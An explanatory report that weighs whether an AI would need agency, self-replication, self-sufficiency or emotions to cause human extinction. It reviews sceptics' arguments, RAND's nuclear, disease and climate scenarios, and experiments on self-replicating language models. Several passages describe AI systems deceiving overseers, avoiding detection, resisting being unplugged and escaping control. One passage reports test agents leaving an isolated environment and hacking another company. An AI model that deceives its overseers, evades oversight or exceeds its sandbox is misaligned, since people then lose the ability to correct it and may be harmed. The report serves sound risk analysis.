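# Must an AI Have Agency, Self-Reproduction and Emotions to Threaten Human Extinction?

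## What the question means

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help cause, the end of the human species. Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this risk, and part of the disagreement is about what properties an AI would need to pose it. Some sceptics hold that the AI would have to resemble a living creature, one that acts on its own for years, copies and defends itself, and wants to do harm. Their opponents reply that some of these properties follow from pursuing almost any goal, that others matter only in some extinction scenarios, and that people can supply any that the AI lacks.

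The argument reached a wide public in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither the statement nor the press release described how the extinction would come about. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected to this omission in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, a set of comments for journalists. Cristianini asked "which specific scenario could lead to the extinction of 8 billion individuals".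 Cristianini thought that unemployment, misinformation and discrimination would not cause extinction, and that the signatories owed everyone else an explanation of what would.

That demand is fair. It also makes a vague worry specific enough to examine, because anyone who describes a path to extinction has to say what the AI does, and therefore what it must be able to do.

### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

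Extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. This is a very high threshold. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on how an AI might cause extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reported in 2025 that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, more than a hundred times that number.

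A global catastrophe is worldwide harm that can kill billions but leaves survivors able to rebuild. Loss of control is a lasting state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, and it need not kill anyone.

An AI would need different properties for each of these. Nuclear war is one example of a global catastrophe. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, told the Science Media Centre that the AI systems of 2023 could possibly produce disinformation and fake evidence powerful enough to tip a conflict into a nuclear exchange. Such a system would have to be persuasive, but it wouldn't need its own plan or a way to survive the war.

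Suppose that an AI set out to kill everyone with engineered diseases. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and killing them would take further action while power grids and supply chains were failing. An AI working alone would then have to keep running without the people who used to maintain it.

The requirements are different again for loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI forecasting newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Such systems would have to defeat every attempt to correct them, but they would not need a robot workforce, and they would have a practical reason to keep people alive.

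Loss of control and extinction can each happen without the other. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that even when people can never regain control, not all cases end in extinction or catastrophe, and some end in dystopia or the marginalisation of humanity. If a cult used a perfectly obedient AI to design a disease that killed everyone, the AI would have been under the cult's control throughout.

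(Definitions of loss of control vary a good deal, and the choice can settle the answer in advance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature and found no agreed meaning. They proposed three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can contain at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe. Extinction belongs only to the strict degree. At the loose end, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control through the setting and achieving of goals, and concludes that people can lose some of it to AI far below human-beating intelligence. On that definition hardly any special properties are necessary. It tells us little about extinction, though.)

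### Agents, tools and copies

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal, adjusting to what happens. A tool AI answers or computes on request, and people take any action themselves. For example, a program acts as a tool when it finds the cheapest flight to Lisbon for someone who then buys the ticket. It acts as an agent if it searches, finds the flight full, picks another date and buys the ticket itself.

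Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, adopt a division of agency into four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can bring about), the complexity of its goals, and generality across kinds of task. Autonomy is the ability to keep working towards a goal without human direction. One can measure it by how long an agent can work unattended, which may be ten minutes for one agent and a week for another. Autonomy is separate from intelligence. A program that proves hard theorems on request and then stops is very intelligent but has almost no autonomy.

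The leading AI systems of late 2026 can do much more than the chatbots of 2023. They write and run software, operate other programs, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. This was not the only such incident. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 reports of incidents with AI agents, and in 20 of them the agent's environment had allowed an out-of-bounds action to take effect.

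Self-replication means making a working copy of oneself. Software can be replicated by copying and running a program, which is far easier than building new machines to replicate hardware. Uuk and colleagues divide software replication into two steps. The system must first copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to an outside server and then adapt to its new environment.

Self-sufficiency takes much more than self-replication. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots behind them, that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra describes factories, mines and chip plants that run with no physical or mental labour from people. A program that has copied itself onto ten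 thousand servers will still stop when the power station does. Cotra's definition also applies to a population and its machinery, so no single program could meet it.

### Feelings, motives and goals

In this report, a motive is whatever leads a system to bring about one outcome rather than another. In everyday speech, a motive also involves a feeling. People kill out of hatred or greed, so a machine that feels nothing seems to have no reason to kill. Whether that inference holds for machines is part of the dispute, so the definition used here leaves it open. An emotion is a state such as fear or anger, which in people combines a feeling with a tendency to act in a particular way.

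A machine could have one of those two parts without the other. Feeling an emotion means having an experience, so there is something it is like to be afraid. Nobody has a test for this in AI systems. Thomas told the Science Media Centre that there is no definitive way to detect whether a system is conscious, and no agreement on what "conscious" means.

Having an internal representation that works like an emotion is a different matter, and researchers can look for one. Language models sometimes act as if they had emotions, for instance by saying they are sorry for a mistake. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports finding internal representations of emotion concepts in one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such representations could influence what a model does much as fear influences what an animal does. Finding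 them does not show whether the model feels anything.

A system can have a goal without having any state that resembles ambition. A chess program, for example, selects moves that lead to checkmate.

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else. A delivery robot's final goal might be to deliver parcels, and charging its battery would then be an instrumental goal. A charged battery would also help with nearly any other job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalises this point, holding that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If the thesis is right, a system could resist people who were in the way of something it needed, without any ill will towards them.

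A misaligned system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended, which can happen without any malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In misuse, the malice comes from people who deliberately use an AI system to cause harm.

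Bengio and colleagues also list capabilities that bear on loss of control, including deception, and define each by a system's observable outputs and their effects. They add that the definitions assume nothing about consciousness or experience. This keeps the capabilities testable, but it can't by itself refute the view that real deception requires a mind. It does show that a system with or without a mind could produce false beliefs in its overseers, with all the consequences that follow.

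### Necessary for what, and in whom

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it. A forest fire needs oxygen, but it doesn't need a dropped match, because lightning can also start one. Similarly, a single workable route to extinction that involves no emotions would show that emotions are unnecessary, even if they played a part in every other route. An unnecessary property may still make the outcome much more likely, as dropped matches do with forest fires. Even when all the necessary conditions are met, the outcome may not happen.

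Claims in this field that a property is necessary usually hold only within a particular scenario. Uuk and colleagues assess eight properties, including agency, autonomous replication and self-preservation, which they present as necessary contributors to loss of control. Their study covers systems that actively seek power but leaves out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions, so their list doesn't cover every way of losing control. Vermeer's requirements in Scientific American have a similar limit. They include an objective to cause extinction, which an AI needs if it pursues extinction itself, but not necessarily if it serves somebody else's project.

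There is a further ambiguity, and it causes a good deal of talking past one another. When someone asks whether a dangerous AI must have some property, they may be asking any of three things:

1. Must one AI system have the property itself?
2. Must the AI and the people using it have the property between them?
3. Must anyone or anything have it, or could the harm come from many interacting systems of which none has it?

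These are the single-system, combined and distributed readings. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* contains an argument for each. The argument from "competent malign agents" fits the single-system reading. In that argument, developers build systems that pursue goals, the goals tend to be bad, and the systems have the power to achieve them against human opposition. Most sceptics attack this scenario, and here it makes sense to ask whether the machine can plan, persist and look after itself.

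On the combined reading, a person can supply what the AI lacks. AI Impacts observes that large projects have always needed many workers, which has hampered anyone hoping to end humanity, since few people would join and many would try to stop it. AI that replaces the workers removes this obstacle, and the motive is still entirely human. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risk comes from the people in control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that loss of control could itself result from people deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

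Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, offered a common reassurance when he told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that humans ultimately set the goals of AI systems, which he called a strong safeguard. He also conceded that someone might set a dangerous goal by accident or out of malice. The safeguard therefore addresses the worry about a machine with a will of its own, but it doesn't protect against a user who intends harm.

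The distributed reading does not require anyone to want extinction. Suppose that every company and army hands more decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, until the decisions are too fast and complex for people to review. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control. It could happen without any system resisting shutdown or copying itself, and without anyone intending it. AI Impacts describes the mechanism as competition, in which behaviour that survives well spreads even if all parties would prefer to avoid it. This is a fairly persuasive account of how people could lose control, but a much weaker account of extinction, because losing control would not by itself kill everyone. The argument needs a further step that would, down to the last isolated community.

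## The argument that a dangerous AI must resemble a living thing

The sceptical argument has five requirements, a claim about AI systems and a conclusion:

1. To wipe out humanity, an AI would have to act for years without human direction.
2. It would have to keep itself running without people, which includes finding energy and repairing its machines.
3. It would have to make working copies of itself.
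4. It would have to defend itself against people who tried to stop it.
5. It would need a motive to harm people.
6. AI systems have none of these properties.
7. Therefore AI systems pose no threat of extinction.

This list combines the views of several authors, none of whom requires all five properties. Some of them doubt that a machine would want to do harm. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told worried readers to relax because AI with intentions of its own was still far off. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun attributed fears of a takeover to a misunderstanding of AI.

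Other authors ask how the machine would keep working. In *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023), Blair Fix puts the risk at "precisely zero" for an AI without a self-sustaining body. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in the magazine Noema (2023), point to the industry that AI depends on. Mueller's *The Myth of AGI* compares machines with living beings in general. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists four requirements from Michael Vermeer of RAND, whose study of extinction scenarios was discussed earlier.

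| Author | What the AI would need |
|---|---|
| Brooks, in Robohub | Intentions of its own |
| Zador and LeCun, in Scientific American | A drive to dominate |
| Fix, in Economics from the Top Down | A body that sustains and copies itself |
| Richards and colleagues | A fully automated economy, from mines to chip factories |
| Mueller | A living thing's ability to find its own resources and replicate |
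| Vermeer, in ConsumerAffairs | The aim of extinction, control of the means, human helpers and concealment, and the ability to carry on after society collapses |

Defence against people appears in the table only as Vermeer's concealment, but some of the others take it for granted. Fix, for instance, thinks the worst that can happen is that a program goes rogue and someone unplugs it, which assumes the program could not stop them.

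A sceptic can reject one requirement and accept nearly everything else. A 2025 post on Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science, expressed no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so. It questioned the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had preferences.

The argument is valid, and it is harder to refute than it may look. If even one of the five properties is necessary and AI systems can never have it, the conclusion follows, whether or not they can have the other four. To refute the argument, an opponent must describe at least one complete route to extinction on which the AI, with whatever help it gets from people, has everything the route requires. Showing separately that each property is unnecessary is not enough. Suppose one route requires the AI to be self-sufficient but not to have a motive, and another requires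 a motive but not self-sufficiency. Neither property is then necessary, but if AI systems can have neither, both routes are impossible.

The comparison with living things appears in research on existential risk from AI and is not an invention of sceptics. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that a considerable proportion describe an uncontrollable AI in terms of consciousness, sentience, autonomy or similar states. One of those papers describes AI developing motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Pointing out that AI systems are not alive and show no sign of fearing death is a good reply to a paper like that.

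The reply is much weaker against accounts that never mention such states. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) hold that AI could contribute to extinction without consciousness, hostility or any intention to harm. They list five properties that matter for an AI acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence. But they say that not every route to extinction requires all five, since a system with little autonomy could still help a person who meant harm.

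### Does intelligence depend on being alive?

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, offers a reason to think that the five properties belong together. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that is competent across the whole range of human tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, December 2025), Mueller argues that the fear of AGI rests on three connected fallacies.

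The argument's main premise is that intelligence serves life. Living things have to find their own resources and replicate, and intelligence helps them do both. An AI system does neither for itself, because people build it, supply its power and decide whether to make another. On this view, it is a mistake to expect a machine that isn't alive to have the general, self-directed intelligence of an animal.

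It is hard to dispute that evolution produced general competence in animals because competence helped them survive and breed. But this history doesn't establish the much stronger claim that nothing can become generally competent unless it has to keep itself alive. Evolution also produced eyes because seeing helped animals survive, yet a camera can form an image without having to keep itself alive.

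One model can now do many kinds of skilled work, which makes it much harder to defend Mueller by answering that generality is a special case. A defender might say that an animal has to cope with whatever turns up, such as a drought or a new predator, whereas engineers prepare a machine for tasks they have thought of. This was a reasonable guess when chess programs could only play chess. But Arend Hintze, who studies whether language models could count as a form of life, reports in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that the model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it and checked the results. Claude learned to program without needing the skill to get food.

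Developers do select among AI systems, but mostly for usefulness. HumanProgress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* compares this to the domestication of animals, in which people decide which animals breed, to argue that AI systems will not acquire a drive to survive just by becoming intelligent. That may well be right, but if selection for usefulness can produce competence in something that isn't alive, then competence does not depend on life in the way Mueller's premise requires.

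(These two sceptical arguments are in tension. Mueller ties intelligence to life, so that a machine cannot have the general kind. The HumanProgress essay separates them, so that a very intelligent machine can have no ambitions at all. A sceptic can use one or the other, but using both means saying that intelligence does and does not come with the drives of a living thing.)

Hintze points out that no known organism is strictly self-sufficient, which complicates the other half of the premise, that living things find their own resources. People need a mate to reproduce, and they need amino acids that their bodies can't make. A virus uses its host's entire machinery for copying itself. Viruses also have no motive, yet they have killed enormous numbers of people.

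Depending on people may give an AI a reason to spare them, but it does not make the AI unable to kill them. A sceptic could fairly reply that a virus that killed every host would disappear too, but the hosts would already have died.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) interviews the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who holds a narrower version of the living-being premise. He works in a tradition that starts from the living cell, which continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and dies if it stops. On this account, things can be good or bad for the cell because its existence is always at stake. A language model's existence does not depend on what it writes, and a wrong answer leaves its structure intact.

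Di Paolo concludes that an AI would need a self-maintaining body before it could care about surviving. Di Paolo illustrates this with an imaginary robot that loses its skills when it doesn't practise them and overheats when it does. This robot might suggest leaving a job until tomorrow when asked to do it.

This claim is much better supported than the claim that machines cannot be competent, because it concerns only whether they care. It does not settle how much damage an uncaring system could do. In the same essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who rejects the idea that AI systems have a survival instinct, warns that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". Mitchell was not discussing extinction, but her point applies to any argument that infers what a system can do from what it feels.

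### The long chain of ifs

Sceptics also argue from the sheer number of requirements. Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, did so in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster* (2014), an article for The Guardian. Winfield granted that there would be a problem if all of the following happened:

- people succeed in building an AI equivalent to a human;
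- the AI acquires a full understanding of how it works;
- it improves itself into a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability;
- the superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice;
- people fail to pull the plug.

Winfield thought this possible but improbable. Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, quoted the passage in a 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, and added that a failure at any point in the sequence would prevent the apocalypse.

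This is correct for a single route, and it is a useful warning because people easily forget the ifs in a vivid story. Bareis and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, make a similar complaint about "if and then" scenarios, in which the condition is gradually shortened until an imagined future is treated as one that is on its way. But to conclude that the risk is tiny because there are many ifs, one must also assume that the conditions are more or less independent and that there is no other route.

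Here is an example with invented numbers. They are illustrative only, and nobody has measured anything like them. Suppose that extinction by some route requires five conditions and that each has a 50% chance of being met. If the conditions are independent, like five tosses of a coin, the chance of meeting all of them is

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03,$$

or about 3%.

Now suppose that meeting the first condition makes each of the other four 90% likely, and that these four are otherwise independent of each other. The chance becomes

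$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.33,$$

or about 33%, more than ten times as high. The change does not require any condition to be likelier on its own. If each of the other four has a 10% chance when the first is not met, each still has a 50% chance overall. Someone who looked at the conditions one by one would see the same five coin tosses as before.

Dependence can also favour the sceptic. If meeting the first condition made each of the others only 10% likely, the chance of meeting all five would fall to 0.005%. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had roughly this in mind when he said, in a remark Shermer quotes, that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. The early steps of a takeover would then make the later ones harder.

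Some steps in Winfield's chain clearly make later ones more likely. A system that understood how it worked would be better placed to improve itself, and a superintelligence would be harder to unplug than a weaker system. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues, in line with the instrumental convergence thesis, that a superintelligence would foresee any attempt to unplug it and stop the attempt. If Russell is right, several items on the sceptics' list have a common cause, since an AI that could plan for years would also have a reason to defend and copy itself. Whether real systems behave like this is contested, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps cannot settle the matter, because one must already assume an answer to multiply them.

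Then there are the other routes. Suppose that a separate route has a 2% chance and needs none of the five conditions. If it is independent of the first route, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03125)(1 - 0.02) \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5%. This matters most when a sceptic is sure that one of the five conditions is impossible. The first route then has no chance at all, but the total is still 2%.

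Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about formulas that multiply factors such as capability, autonomy and access into a single risk score. A zero for any factor makes the whole score zero, and they think this needs to be justified for each route. For example, an AI with no direct access to the world can still affect it through a person.

One of Winfield's own links may be unnecessary in this way. An AI would hardly need a full understanding of how it works in order to improve itself, given that engineers improve AI models every few months without fully understanding them. People could also do the improving. If a link is unnecessary, its improbability should not bring the total down. (Winfield's chain is more careful on another point, because it allows for an AI that consumes resources by accident. The motive to harm in the five-part argument is already missing from it.)

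Winfield's second article, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), compared worrying about the singularity to worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel. The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence escapes human control. Describing the terrible consequences of an invention gives no reason to think that anyone will invent it. This was a reasonable objection in 2014 to spending much effort on the question, but it is weaker now. Faster-than-light travel is no closer, while AI systems do many jobs that no machine could do then. The same progress weakens Shermer's further argument that AI was developing slowly enough to leave time for checks at each stage.

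### Lacking a property, being unable to have it, and needing it

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that AI systems now lack some property, that they can never have it, and that an AI would need it to cause extinction. Examining existing systems can establish the first claim. The second requires a principle that rules the property out. The third requires considering every route to extinction, including those in which people carry out some of the steps.

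The five-part argument needs more than the first claim. If AI systems merely lack the properties today, the conclusion holds only for today, and someone has to keep checking whether they have gained them. For example, a sceptic's claim in 2023 that no AI could work unattended for more than a few minutes may have been fair at the time, but it wouldn't tell us much about the systems of 2033.

Few of these sceptics rule out a dangerous AI entirely. Richards and colleagues write that AI depends on people "for now", and call extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible. Di Paolo calls a machine with a self-maintaining body "not inconceivable". Vermeer thinks that an AI without all four of the RAND requirements would fail, but adds that developers are already building those capabilities, even if unintentionally. Fix comes closest to ruling it out, and would bet that only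 evolution could produce a machine that survives better than living things. But Fix also concedes that machines might learn to sustain and copy themselves.

Hintze's experiments test whether a language model can have one supposed mark of life. Biologists have no agreed definition of life. Hintze uses a well-known one, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", without the word "chemical". The experiments have to show that a model can produce offspring that inherit its variations and reproduce in turn.

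The experiments began with a very small language model of about 1.2 million weights. When prompted, the model writes a string of computer code, which serves as its genome. A surrounding program runs that code, which trains a new model to write the same string. Any mistake in the string is a mutation.

Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each parent. Between 14 and 15 of each 20 were exact copies, and the rest were defective, because almost any change to working code breaks it. Hintze then added comment lines, which the computer copies but never runs, to the genome. A mutation in one of these lines turned the word "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. In later experiments, selection made such models better at copying themselves, and one lineage evolved a perfect controller for a simple task.

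So a language model can reproduce and evolve, given an environment that runs the code and does the training. This refutes the claim that language models cannot do so, at least for very small models, but it is far from showing that the leading models could. Hintze also tried the teaching method on a real pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which is hundreds of times larger than the first model but still tiny by current standards. The parent passed on its genome almost exactly but its knowledge only in part. Hintze judges that large models cannot reproduce in this way for now, for both technical and economic reasons.

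The same experiments are also relevant to whether a dangerous AI would need to be alive. Exact copies of a large model's weights have no variation, so they do not evolve. A population of them would therefore not be alive under the Darwinian definition, even though each copy would be as capable as the original. The models that currently meet the definition are very small and good at one narrow task. Hintze thinks they still deserve attention because someone could cheaply breed one to exploit a security weakness.

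## What killing everyone would require

Refuting the five-part argument requires describing a complete route to extinction. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, looked for one and published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill everyone.

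They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They took three dangers that many people already see as threats to humanity (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and asked what an AI would have to do to kill everyone with each, not whether it would try. They counted only complete extinction, which makes their findings hard to compare with most estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes the worst kind of catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who give such estimates mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

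### What the RAND team found

The nine nuclear powers together have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would probably survive. People are too numerous and spread out to target directly, and the warheads couldn't contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

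The team considered three ways AI might start a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could break into the launch systems. According to The Sociable's news article *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by any of these routes. This finding rests largely on what the weapons can do, so it doesn't rule out AI starting a nuclear war.

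In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed review of extinction risks, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly. The main danger is that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One group of modellers estimates that a war between Russia and the United States would kill more than five billion people, which would still leave about three billion alive. Another group expects much less smoke.

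Vermeer's team found disease harder to dismiss. They thought that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but they would not rule it out. Experts disagree widely about the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two biosecurity researchers who called the likelihood of extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century. Nothing like this has ever happened, so there is no track record to settle the disagreement.

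The team did not consider ordinary climate change an extinction threat, because survivors could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can produce far more powerful greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them would leave nowhere for people to live. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, they call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They add that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in it. This is awkward for a study of AI, because the scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis might not need AI.

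Vermeer concluded that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. A search through three methods could refute the claim that no route exists, but it could never confirm it, because an AI might use a fourth. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The disease scenario does not refute it, because a threat that the team merely could not rule out is not a conclusive one. But the conclusion of the five-part argument is that AI systems pose *no* threat of extinction, and a route that nobody can rule out is a problem for that claim.

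### The last few thousand survivors

Suppose that the threshold for recovery, which Vermeer puts at a few thousand people, is 5,000 out of a world population of 8.1 billion. To get below it, a catastrophe would have to kill more than

$$1 - \frac{5{,}000}{8{,}100{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999994$$

of all people, or about 99.99994%.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.1 billion |
|---|---|
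| 90% | 810 million |
| 99% | 81 million |
| 99.9% | 8.1 million |
| 99.99% | 810,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,100 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |

The top row has a historical parallel. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried over by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. This was among the worst things ever to happen to any group of people, but some survived, and their descendants are alive today.

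Going from killing 99.99% of people to killing 99.99994% would mean reducing 810,000 survivors to 5,000, or killing 161 of every 162 people remaining. Those survivors would include a disproportionate number of people who lived in the most remote places, or who had understood the danger early and shut themselves in.

A little algebra shows why a deadlier disease would not solve this problem for an attacker. Suppose that a disease reaches a fraction $r$ of the population $N$ and kills a fraction $l$ of the people it reaches. The number of survivors is then

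$$N(1 - rl).$$

If the disease killed everyone it infected ($l = 1$) but missed one person in a thousand ($r = 0.999$), 8.1 million people would survive. Since $rl$ can't be larger than either $r$ or $l$, both would have to exceed 99.99994% to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. Lethality depends mostly on the disease, but people would respond to an outbreak, and their response would heavily affect its reach. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, any catastrophe that caused extinction would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment and also overcome our ability to learn about it and react.

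This is why the RAND team concluded that an AI using disease would then need to act against the isolated groups. The team thought that by that point the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Some sceptics think this rules out human extinction by AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opposing views of AI risk into chains of claims, sets out one speaker's version of the argument. The speaker holds that current and near-future AI cannot sustain itself without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence will probably arrive before AI that can. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would therefore die out while some people lived on. This is a good argument about any attack that needs a second stage, but it does not apply to a process that would continue after the AI had stopped, such as the overheating of the atmosphere.

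The RAND team thought that a capable adversary might combine several methods. Suppose two catastrophes would each spare one person in 10,000 (again, the numbers are only an illustration). If surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, together they would spare one person in 100 million, or 81 people. If the same people survived both, 810,000 would remain, as many as after one catastrophe. The actual number would probably be somewhere in between, because a remote island with its own food would protect people from many kinds of disaster. Combining methods would help an attacker most if the second method reached the people who had escaped the first, which is again a form of follow-up action.

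The threshold of 5,000 is much less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. Five thousand people in one valley could find partners and share skills, but the same number split into a hundred groups on separate coasts, unaware of one another, might be unable to do either. So a species could die out from a larger number of survivors than the table suggests. The RAND team also warned that a shrunken population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to recover.

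ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that natural hazards such as eruptions and asteroid impacts have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. At that rate, that further risk would be at most about 1.1% over 10,000 years of recovery. This probably favors the survivors' chances, but not decisively. Unlike early humans, most people today don't know how to live without shops or power grids, and survivors of a deliberate catastrophe would face other dangers besides natural hazards.

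### RAND's four requirements and the five-part list

From these scenarios the RAND team drew four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough;
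4. the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it.

The list resembles the sceptics' five-part list, but the two don't match.

| In the five-part argument | Nearest RAND requirement |
|---|---|
| Acting for years without human direction | None of its own, though the scenarios involve long and complicated work |
| Keeping itself running without people | Surviving and operating without human maintainers |
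| Making working copies of itself | None |
| Defending itself against people | Persuading, deceiving and avoiding detection |
| A motive to harm people | The objective of causing extinction |
| None | Control of physical systems |

Self-replication is absent from RAND's list. Three people spent their time trying to describe how an AI could exterminate the species, and they did not find that it had to copy itself. (Perhaps the fourth requirement brings some of it back, since hardware wears out and something would have to build replacements. But making a new cooling fan is not reproduction.)

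The requirements don't include emotion either. The first concerns only the AI's goal, so a system as unfeeling as a chess program could meet it.

The third requirement differs from self-defence, which takes strength or speed. An AI that nobody suspects doesn't need to defend itself, and one with human helpers can leave much of the physical work to them. RAND's AI would therefore rely more on deception than on force, at least until society begins to collapse.

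RAND's case that all four are necessary looks weakest for the objective of extinction. Vermeer includes it on the grounds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. In the climate scenario, for example, an AI would have to organise the production of gases on a huge scale and hide it from everyone who might object. This shows that the AI would have to produce and conceal the gases on purpose, but not that it would have to want the result. A factory owner who secretly dumps poison in a river intends the dumping and the secrecy, but may have no wish to kill the people downstream. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI of this kind, a highly capable system that treats human oversight as an obstacle to get around and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale, causing extinction because it is indifferent to whether people survive.

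A defender of RAND could reply that such an AI would have to know what it was doing to people and carry on regardless, and that this is close enough to having an objective. That may be right, but the difference matters a good deal for the five-part argument, because doubting that a machine could ever want to harm people is no reason to doubt that it could fail to care.

An AI may also not need to be able to survive without people in every scenario. According to The Sociable, RAND thought an AI in the climate scenario would need to have the objective, organise the manufacture of the gases and conceal it, but did not list outlasting humanity. That makes sense, because the AI would need to follow up only if some communities could shelter from the danger, and a planet with no habitable places would offer no shelter. Once the gases were in the air, the AI could stop working. Some people might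 hold out in sealed refuges for a while, and somebody or something might have to stop them from repairing the damage. Even so, RAND's scenario makes it doubtful that every route to extinction requires an AI that can live without us.

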